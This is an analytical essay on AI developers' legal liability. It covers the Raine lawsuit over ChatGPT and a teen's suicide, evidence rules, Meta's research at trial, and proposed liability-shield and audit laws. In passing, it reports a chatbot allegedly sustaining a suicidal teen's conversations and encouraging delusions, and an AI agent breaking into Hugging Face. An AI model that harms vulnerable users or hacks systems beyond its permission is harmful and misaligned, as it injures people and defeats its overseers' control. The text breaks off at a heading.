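Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was then running the GPT-4o model. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

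In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for signs of harm, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They also say that OpenAI never ended a conversation with Adam, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text. If a jury accepted this account, the flags would show that OpenAI had notice of the danger to one identifiable user.

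The family filed its first complaint before it could have obtained much from OpenAI, but it had Adam's side of the conversations on his own devices. OpenAI also lets outside programmers use its moderation tool for free. The family's lawyers may therefore have produced the scores by running the saved chats through the tool, rather than taking them from records OpenAI made at the time. If so, the scores prove that OpenAI's technology could recognise the danger, but not that anyone at the company, or any live system, did. Only OpenAI's records can settle whether the danger was recognised at the time.

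The Raines quote OpenAI's documentation as claiming that the tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but it gave a score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations. The published figure makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have recognised a user in crisis, and the 0% score suggests that the system was less capable than advertised.

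The family also uses OpenAI's published test results against it. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, the GPT-5 system card from August 2025 shows GPT-4o scoring 100% on self-harm instructions in single-question tests but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before releasing it, and so hid a weakness in the long conversations that the product encouraged. The inference is plausible, but the two sets contained different prompts, so some of the drop may come from harder questions. The card also appeared four months after Adam died, so the plaintiffs still need to find out when OpenAI first had the lower figure.

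OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chats shows the chatbot did not cause his death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also said he told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The family relies on the same transcripts to argue about causation, counting 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam's own.

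OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product, and that Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, bars the claims. NBC News' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, which the company supported by citing its public safety scorecard. This is the clearest example so far of a developer using published results as a defence. A scorecard can show which tests took place and what the scores were, but not whether the tests covered long conversations with a distressed teenager, which is where the family says the model failed. Citing the scorecard also makes the underlying tests relevant, which gives the Raines a strong argument for seeing all of them in discovery.

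The case has since slowed down. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on February 3, joined it to 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT, under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused the cases and barred further discovery motions until a new judge took over. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Coordination makes any internal safety record more important, because once OpenAI produces it, lawyers for every family will be able to use it.

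### What OpenAI knew in other cases

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. His family is suing OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate is suing in state court, where its case is part of the coordinated proceeding. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue alongside the state case. He decided only that the two cases differ enough to proceed separately.

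On the same day, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked. His former girlfriend alleges that he used ChatGPT to harass her and that OpenAI's automated system had already flagged his account. The temporary emergency order, described in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), did not settle what OpenAI knew.

Victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI because the gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In November 2026, it asked the court to dismiss the plaintiffs' amended claims as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

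That defence is available only when the developer's monitoring recorded nothing alarming. OpenAI could not easily use it over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because employees had read the user's messages and argued about whether to call the police. More monitoring leaves a developer with fewer cases in which it can honestly plead ignorance. In court, this creates the incentive Wagner described, although more monitoring also gives the developer more chances to prevent the harm.

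### A company's own words

Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof that it is true. An exception covers an opponent's own statements, so the Raines can show a jury OpenAI's blog posts and system cards as evidence that what they say is true. OpenAI cannot use that exception for its own documents. To prove that GPT-4o did well in testing, it will usually need an employee to testify about the tests or to show that the results are routine business records, and the plaintiffs can cross-examine that employee. Plaintiffs can therefore use published results more easily than the developer that published them can.

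On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI published a post saying it had learned over time that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". The Raines treat this as an admission that OpenAI knew of the flaw while it sold the product. They also suggest that the lawsuit forced the company to disclose it, though OpenAI had little time to respond to a suit filed the same day. "Learned over time" implies that OpenAI knew before it published the post, but the phrase gives no date, and OpenAI can argue that it learned of the problem after April.

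Other plaintiffs have copied the technique. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) treats OpenAI's published statements about GPT-4o as an admission, and the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes a reply from Altman to safety staff. Lines also sues for negligent undertaking, a doctrine under which a company that volunteers to protect people can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if it had no duty to protect them. A developer that advertises its monitoring of users in crisis may expose itself to this claim.

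Employees' statements are harder to use as evidence against their company in California state courts than in federal court. The federal rule treats an employee's statement as the company's own if it concerns a matter within the employee's job. California generally requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company, which tends to mean senior staff. A junior researcher's memo can still be used to show that managers were warned, because that use doesn't depend on whether the memo was correct.

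### Improvements made after an injury

Companies often fix a product after an accident, and US evidence law is designed not to discourage them. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made the earlier injury less likely. Plaintiffs may use it for other purposes, such as proving that a safer design was possible if the company denies it.

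Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits the use of later repairs as evidence of fault, but it does not necessarily cover the study that led to a repair. Many federal courts have admitted tests and investigations done after an accident, reasoning that a report does not by itself make anyone safer. So if OpenAI responds to an injury by measuring how often a model fails in long conversations and then retraining it, a court may exclude the retraining but admit the failure rate.

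California protects companies less, because its rule covers negligence but not strict liability, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The court thought it unrealistic that a mass manufacturer would leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, to keep a redesign from a jury. The Raines are suing under both negligence and strict liability, and OpenAI introduced parental controls after Adam's death. A jury could probably consider the controls on the strict liability claims but not as proof of negligence, and the judge would have to instruct jurors on that limit.

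If, after the killings, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to delusions, the mother's estate in the Soelberg lawsuits could offer that change as proof of a defect in state court, but the son's estate could not do so in federal court.

### The 0.15% disclosure

In late October 2025, days after the Raines amended their complaint, OpenAI published its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users may be planning suicide. It gave the same percentage for users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for those who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the estimates a lot.

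OpenAI published the figures when it announced an improved version of GPT-5. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and said the new version behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. It also promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. The user estimates showed the scale of the problem, and the test scores made OpenAI appear to be dealing with it. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said the company could relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions because it had reduced the serious mental health risks, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to produce evidence of this.

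The 0.15% figure is weak evidence that ChatGPT causes suicidal thinking. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a product with 800 million weekly users would have many such users even if it did no harm. The figure is much stronger evidence of notice, because anyone injured after October 2025 can argue that OpenAI knew its chatbot was talking to more than a million people a week who might be planning suicide. People injured earlier can ask in discovery when the company first made the estimate and what it did next.

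The 77% score may be a greater legal risk to OpenAI, though it has attracted less attention. A model already in public use had fallen short in nearly a quarter of a set of difficult conversations about suicide. OpenAI can reply that it chose hard cases on purpose, and that it found the problem, fixed most of it and told the public within months. It would be difficult to persuade a jury that a company that did this had consciously disregarded the danger. Publishing the score therefore makes it easier to allege negligence for the period when the older model was in use, but harder to win punitive damages.

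It is unclear how much plaintiffs have used the 0.15% figure. The statements they quote most prominently are those in which OpenAI conceded a fault in a particular model. The Raines, for example, cite its admission that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". A lawyer can connect a concession like that directly to what the chatbot wrote to a client, whereas a percentage of all users gives no information about any individual user.

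### Testing under a lawyer's direction

Having lawyers order safety tests may not keep a developer's results out of evidence. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell company lawyers to get legal advice, but not the facts themselves. If engineers email a measured failure rate to the general counsel, the email may be privileged, but the rate is not.

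A separate protection covers documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Capital One claimed this protection after a breach of its customers' data in 2019. Its law firm had hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, but a federal judge ordered Capital One to hand over the report, partly because the bank already paid Mandiant for similar work and would have needed a report anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. AI developers test models before every release for business and regulatory reasons, so they would struggle to argue that they ran those tests because they expected a lawsuit. They would have a better argument for protecting an investigation carried out after a death.

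A company that tells a jury its thorough testing proves it was careful usually loses the right to withhold the rest of that testing as privileged. A developer therefore has to choose between using its testing record in its defense and keeping it confidential. Only legislation could allow both, by creating a special privilege for safety audits.

Plaintiffs may not need the developer's measurements if they can get the raw conversations. In January 2026 a federal judge, Sidney Stein, upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs in a copyright dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI wanted to search the logs itself and hand over the results. The case was not about safety, but a similar order in a safety case would let the plaintiffs' experts count harmful answers themselves,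 even if the developer had avoided measuring its failure rate.

Jurors may also punish a company that seems to be hiding data. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a fatal crash in a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it. It is unclear how much this affected the award, since the jury also heard evidence about how Tesla had marketed Autopilot.

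### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states' complaints share long identical passages. Florida's suit raises similar concerns, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

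The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, describe the states as relying on consumer law without waiting for federal AI rules. Consumer-protection laws generally let a state win by proving that a company deceived people, without proving that the product caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. These laws also give internal measurements a further use, because a bad test result can show that a public assurance was false.

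The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, so the company's voluntary accounts of that incident became evidence within three months. The states also cite whistleblowers' statements and OpenAI's pledge to devote a larger share of computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep. Iowa has added a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

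A developer could try to avoid a deception claim by publishing its bad results, since it would then be harder to accuse of hiding them. But the people who read system cards are mostly researchers and journalists, and US regulators have long held that small print does not correct a misleading headline. So an unfavourable score deep in a long technical document probably won't excuse an advertisement that tells parents the product is safe for children.

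### Lawsuits over a published number

In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, referring to serious invented statements in its summaries. The Attorney General alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that for five years it would either explain how it defines and calculates such figures or have an independent auditor check them.

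The Federal Trade Commission made a similar complaint in 2025 about Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed 98% accuracy, but the Commission said testing had found 53% on general text. Both companies had advertised figures that, in the regulators' view, they could not support. The settlement with Pieces asked the company to disclose more about its figure and did not forbid it from publishing one. A developer that states its method, sample and worst results alongside a headline score runs much less risk of such a complaint.

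Investors can sue over published statements too. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim against Facebook for warning that its users' data might be misused when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused it. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the case. By the same logic, a developer that told investors its safeguards "could" fail, while holding test results in which they had failed, would be exposed to a similar claim. Anthropic avoids this particular problem in its prospectus by acknowledging that people have already circumvented its safeguards.

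In September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. US antitrust law requires an actual agreement, and similar public statements alone are not one. A published test result is weak evidence of such an agreement, because each developer can publish its own without consulting the others. The antitrust risk would grow if rivals agreed to hold back their products whenever a model reached a certain score, so a developer has a reason to publish its measurements separately and decide alone how to respond to them.

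### Meta's research before juries

No jury has yet weighed an AI developer's internal research in a chatbot case, so the best evidence of how jurors might respond comes from social media. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents, including company research on how its products affect users. One slide reported that Instagram made body-image problems worse for about one in three teenage girls. Meta said the figure referred to girls who already had such problems.

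In March 2026 Meta lost two trials within two days. A New Mexico jury found that it had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The total was high because the jury counted thousands of separate violations. In Los Angeles, a jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their services negligently and failed to warn of the danger. It awarded the plaintiff, a young woman who began using the services as a child, $3 million, with Meta responsible for 70%, and added another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and Google said they would appeal. Field (2026) notes in *Product Liability Cases To Watch* that the industry then faced further trials. Bernard and Hendrix report that by October Meta had also settled with state attorneys general.

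In the Los Angeles trial, Meta's lawyers argued that the plaintiff's difficult home life explained her problems. Her lawyers responded with Project MYST, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta had carried out with the University of Chicago. It found that parental supervision had little connection with how well teenagers controlled their social media use, and that teenagers who had been through stressful events reported less control. The jury could infer that Meta knew its products were riskier for children like the plaintiff, and that it could not leave the problem to parents. The study was much stronger evidence of notice than of causation, because it did not measure social media's effects on anyone's health.

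Jurors did not explain which evidence persuaded them. Besides Meta's internal research, they heard from Mark Zuckerberg and expert witnesses, and in New Mexico the state relied on undercover accounts that posed as children. The verdicts therefore show that a company can do internal research and still suffer a large loss in court, but not that Meta would have won if it had done no research. The sums were small for Meta, and the New Mexico penalty was less than one day of its revenue. But the Los Angeles case was a test for thousands of similar claims, and the same studies are available to all of those plaintiffs.

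Another study, Project Mercury, comes closer to proving causation. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to filings by school districts suing in federal court, made public in November 2025, those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta then ended the project and never published the result, and that one employee compared this to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, and that the study showed only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. That is a reasonable objection, because participants knew they had stopped using Facebook. It would probably have been more convincing if Meta had published it with the data in 2020.

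Meta would still have faced legal risk if it had published Mercury. Plaintiffs would have had proof of notice five years earlier, and could have asked why Meta did not change its products. But they could not have alleged that the company concealed its findings, the allegation that best supports punitive damages and a claim of deception. Outside researchers could have repeated the experiment with a better method, and the results might have helped Meta.

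Meta allegedly responded to the 2021 leak by controlling its research more tightly. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about its work on virtual reality. They said that, after the leak, company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies that might reveal harm to children. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that his superiors had ordered his team to delete evidence that strangers had sexually propositioned a child. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can approve many studies and still block those most likely to help a plaintiff. The two jury verdicts were still years away, which suggests that press exposure was enough to change Meta's behaviour.

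In October 2025, in a case brought by the District of Columbia, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain messages in which lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings about harm to teenagers. Privilege does not cover advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud, and she found enough evidence that the lawyers' advice was meant to limit Meta's liability by hiding what it knew. Meta called the messages routine legal discussions and said it had deleted no findings. The ruling gave the District the messages, which a jury may find more damaging than the research itself.

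## Legal protection in exchange for disclosure

Unfavorable safety records can hurt a developer in court, and attorney-client privilege often fails to keep them out of evidence. Some legislators have therefore proposed that developers who publish their safety documents should be harder to sue, or immune from suit. The broadest of these proposals stalled in Illinois in May 2026. A narrower one has been before the US Senate since June 2025.

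### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. The bill would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A harm counted only if the model caused or materially enabled it, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

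To qualify for protection, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. The protocol described how the developer tested for critical harms, and the developer had to follow it until the model's release. The transparency report summarised the results. The developer could redact both documents to protect model security, trade secrets or proprietary information, and unlike under SB 53, it did not have to explain the redactions. It could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

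Most large developers could probably have qualified without publishing anything new. Under the bill, a developer could qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework, and California's SB 53 was already in force. A developer could also qualify by having a similar protocol and agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed.

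OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified that the country should avoid a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Avoiding a patchwork is a good reason for states to accept the same documents, but Illinois could have done that without limiting anyone's right to sue.

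Anthropic opposed the bill, which its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and made them liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

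Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when the company does something highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard for plaintiffs to prove. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get almost total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. The bill's threshold was also odd, because a developer whose carelessness led to 99 deaths could be sued as usual, but at 100 deaths it would be immune. Ramakrishnan's point that a company cannot pay out more than it owns might justify treating the largest disasters differently. But $1 billion is a small fraction of what the leading developers are worth, so the bill would have removed liability for many disasters they could afford to pay for.

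The shield would also have made it riskier for a developer to look for dangers. Proving recklessness usually means proving that the company knew of a serious risk, so an internal test result might be the only evidence that could defeat the shield. Suppose the $50 million of harm in the earlier worked example consists of 100 serious injuries. With the shield, a developer that leaves the test out of its protocol and never learns of the flaw pays nothing, while testing and fixing still costs $2.6 million. The financial advantage of not testing grows from $0.6 million to $2.6 million.

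Cunningham wrote in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reports. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22 without a recorded vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which does not change injured people's existing rights.

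PPC Land also reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested, as an alternative, requiring developers to carry insurance, so that insurers would have to estimate the risks. US nuclear operators already combine strict liability with shared insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Weil cautioned that regulators know fairly well how to prevent nuclear accidents, but that there is no comparable agreement on how to prevent AI accidents.

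### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act. The *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. A patient who received a wrong dose on an AI system's advice could still sue the doctor, but not the developer.

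Before release, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both up to date. The model card would cover training data sources, test methods, performance, limitations and safeguards, and be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers. The specification would contain the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including hidden instructions it receives before a user's message, any guiding document used in training, and guidance for the people who rate its answers. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals clearly about known limitations and failure modes.

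The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. It would have to disclose the failure but not fix it. Suppose it learns on March 1 that its model miscalculates children's doses. If a doctor relies on a wrong dose on March 20, the developer is still immune. If it has published nothing by April 10 and another child is injured, it loses its immunity, provided the missing update caused the injury.

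The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional services. It would not affect the Raine case, since Adam Raine was using ChatGPT on his own. But it would cover some ordinary negligence, because the bill's definition of an error includes false output that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm.

The RISE Act would exchange legal protection for more useful information than SB 3444 would. A doctor who knows that a model is unreliable on children's doses can check those doses, much as careful customers in Polinsky and Shavell's model use published risks to protect themselves. The update rule also penalizes a developer for staying silent about a failure it has found. But the deadline runs only from when the developer "discovers" the failure, so a developer that doesn't look for failures has nothing to report.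 The card is also judged against other developers' cards, so a thin one would qualify if every developer published thin cards.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, but the bill had not become law by its proposed start date of December 1, 2025. By mid-October 2026, Congress had not passed any federal AI law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

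### Protection for passing an audit

A developer can meet a publication requirement while disclosing almost no information. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. A law that granted immunity for publishing would give xAI the same protection as a rival that published hundreds of pages of results.

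One way to avoid this is to have an outsider judge the developer's safety work. The May 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations certify developers. If a certified developer was sued, the court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025). This protection is much weaker than immunity, because plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness. The main benefit to the developer would have been an official endorsement to show the jury. A later California Legislature analysis records opposition to the bill from both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group.

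The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, said in 2025 that it would change the type of legal protection and try again, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). A California State Assembly analysis of the 2026 version describes verifiers as auditors, designated by a state agency, who check an AI system against state law or an advanced safety standard. The governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Other states have moved more cautiously. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April, and Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot programme soon afterwards.

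Certification has value only if auditors sometimes refuse it. Bullock expects that auditors chosen and paid by developers will compete to be the least troublesome unless a regulator supervises them. He thinks the federal Commerce Department could supervise them much better than Illinois, which gave no agency the power to write detailed rules for the audits that SB 315 requires.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create that kind of supervision. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to correct any deficiency, and 30 days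 to publish a redacted copy of the report. Officials could challenge redactions they thought excessive.

The act's audit provisions give immunity to the verifier but not to the developer. If a catastrophe followed, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This could encourage verifiers to write frank reports, since they would not fear being sued for missing something. It would also remove one of the few penalties for a careless audit. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing the licence, so much would depend on how willing the department was to revoke it. As of September, the House had only referred the bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

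### Extra liability for not looking

Several newer proposals would increase developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings (Barnes & Thornburg, 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Trahan circulated a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

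Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking by an agent when they "knew, or had reason to know" that it could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Under that wording, a developer that doesn't test its agent's hacking ability could still be liable, because a court can ask what a test would have shown. If a developer publishes its hacking scores, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, a plaintiff could easily prove that it knew, and the case would then depend on its safeguards.

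Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase developers' liability for failing to look for risks or disclose incidents. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not made reasonable efforts to do so. It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent independent evaluators to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of a company that had hired no such evaluators could be personally liable. He also suggests penalties for a developer that failed to use a safety precaution that a comparable company already used, if the precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

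In the worked example, the developer would test if its failure to investigate raised the award by more than 30%. If the repair cost $40 million instead of $8 million, it would test only if the award were more than 4.5 times the harm. Personal liability for directors might work better for very large harms, because the people who make the decisions would still be at risk when the company could not pay.

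But plaintiffs can collect extra damages only if they win, so victims who cannot show which model injured them will get nothing, no matter how little the developer investigated. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability could fully offset the incentive to avoid finding out about risks, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate, with independent parties checking that they do. His proposal also lets developers disclose to the government instead of the public, so a developer could avoid the extra damages without publishing anything.

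### Older schemes

In several US industries, those who report their own failures already receive legal protection. Most of the schemes below protect confidential reports to a government agency or a specialist body, and the protection often does not cover private lawsuits. None of them gives a company immunity for publishing its findings.

| Scheme | What earns the protection | Who receives the information | What the protection covers |
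|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audit policy | Reporting a violation within 21 days and correcting it, normally within 60 | EPA, which promised to publish the terms of compliance agreements | Part or all of the federal penalty for the seriousness of the violation |
| State audit-privilege laws | Carrying out an environmental audit | Usually nobody outside the company | Use of the audit report as evidence |
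| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Reporting an unsafe event within 10 days | NASA, which publishes reports without names | Penalties against the pilot or other reporter |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act | Sending analysis to a listed patient safety organisation | That organisation | Use of the analysis in court |
| University of Michigan hospital programme | No statutory protection | The injured patient | Nothing, but the hospital offers compensation when it was at fault |

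### Environmental audits

The EPA adopted its audit policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic audits, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid the entire part of the fine that is based on the violation's seriousness. If the company found the violation some other way, that part is reduced by 75%. The EPA still collects any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. The policy does not stop private lawsuits.

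*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself, so companies used the protection mostly where they had little to lose. *Coerced Confessions* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if state law gave them immunity for what they reported. A similar policy for AI would probably bring in few serious disclosures, because AI developers currently face few inspectors, and a company that doesn't expect a fine has little reason to disclose in exchange for a smaller one.

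Toffel and Short reported a more encouraging result in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). Facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their legal compliance and environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less. As in any study of volunteers, some of these facilities may have been improving anyway.

Oregon passed the first state environmental audit-privilege law in 1993, and roughly half the states followed with some mix of privilege and immunity. The EPA opposed privilege, arguing that it encouraged secrecy. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that these laws made manufacturers audit more. This is some evidence that an AI audit privilege would not lead developers to run many more tests. It could have more effect, though, because environmental audits were already routine at many companies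 by then and tests for new AI dangers are not.

A correction deadline would also be hard to apply to AI. A factory can usually repair a leaking tank within 60 days, but no developer has a complete fix for prompt injection. A rule that protected developers only for flaws they had corrected would leave them exposed to liability for the flaws they most need to study.

### Aviation incident reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the next year. NASA removes identifying details from each report, then publishes the reports in a searchable database and warns the industry of hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days normally avoids a fine or suspension, though the FAA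 can still record the violation. Accidents and crimes are excluded. The system has received more than two million reports.

This is probably the best example of how protecting individuals' confidentiality can produce public knowledge, but nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, and there was no comparison group. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

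A related programme lets airline employees report safety problems to a committee of the airline, the FAA and usually the union. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was not getting the full benefit of the programme and that weak guidance had allowed potential abuse. Courts do not always protect these reports from plaintiffs. After a Comair jet crashed while taking off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, killing 49 people, a federal judge refused to treat the airline's reports as privileged. A Florida court had earlier given limited protection to similar material after a crash in Colombia.

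Removing names works in aviation because thousands of pilots make similar mistakes. There are only a few frontier developers, and anyone reading about an agent that broke into Hugging Face would know whose it was. A NASA-style system might work better for the employees of AI companies than for the companies themselves. Employees could report what they had seen without fear of punishment.

### Hospitals

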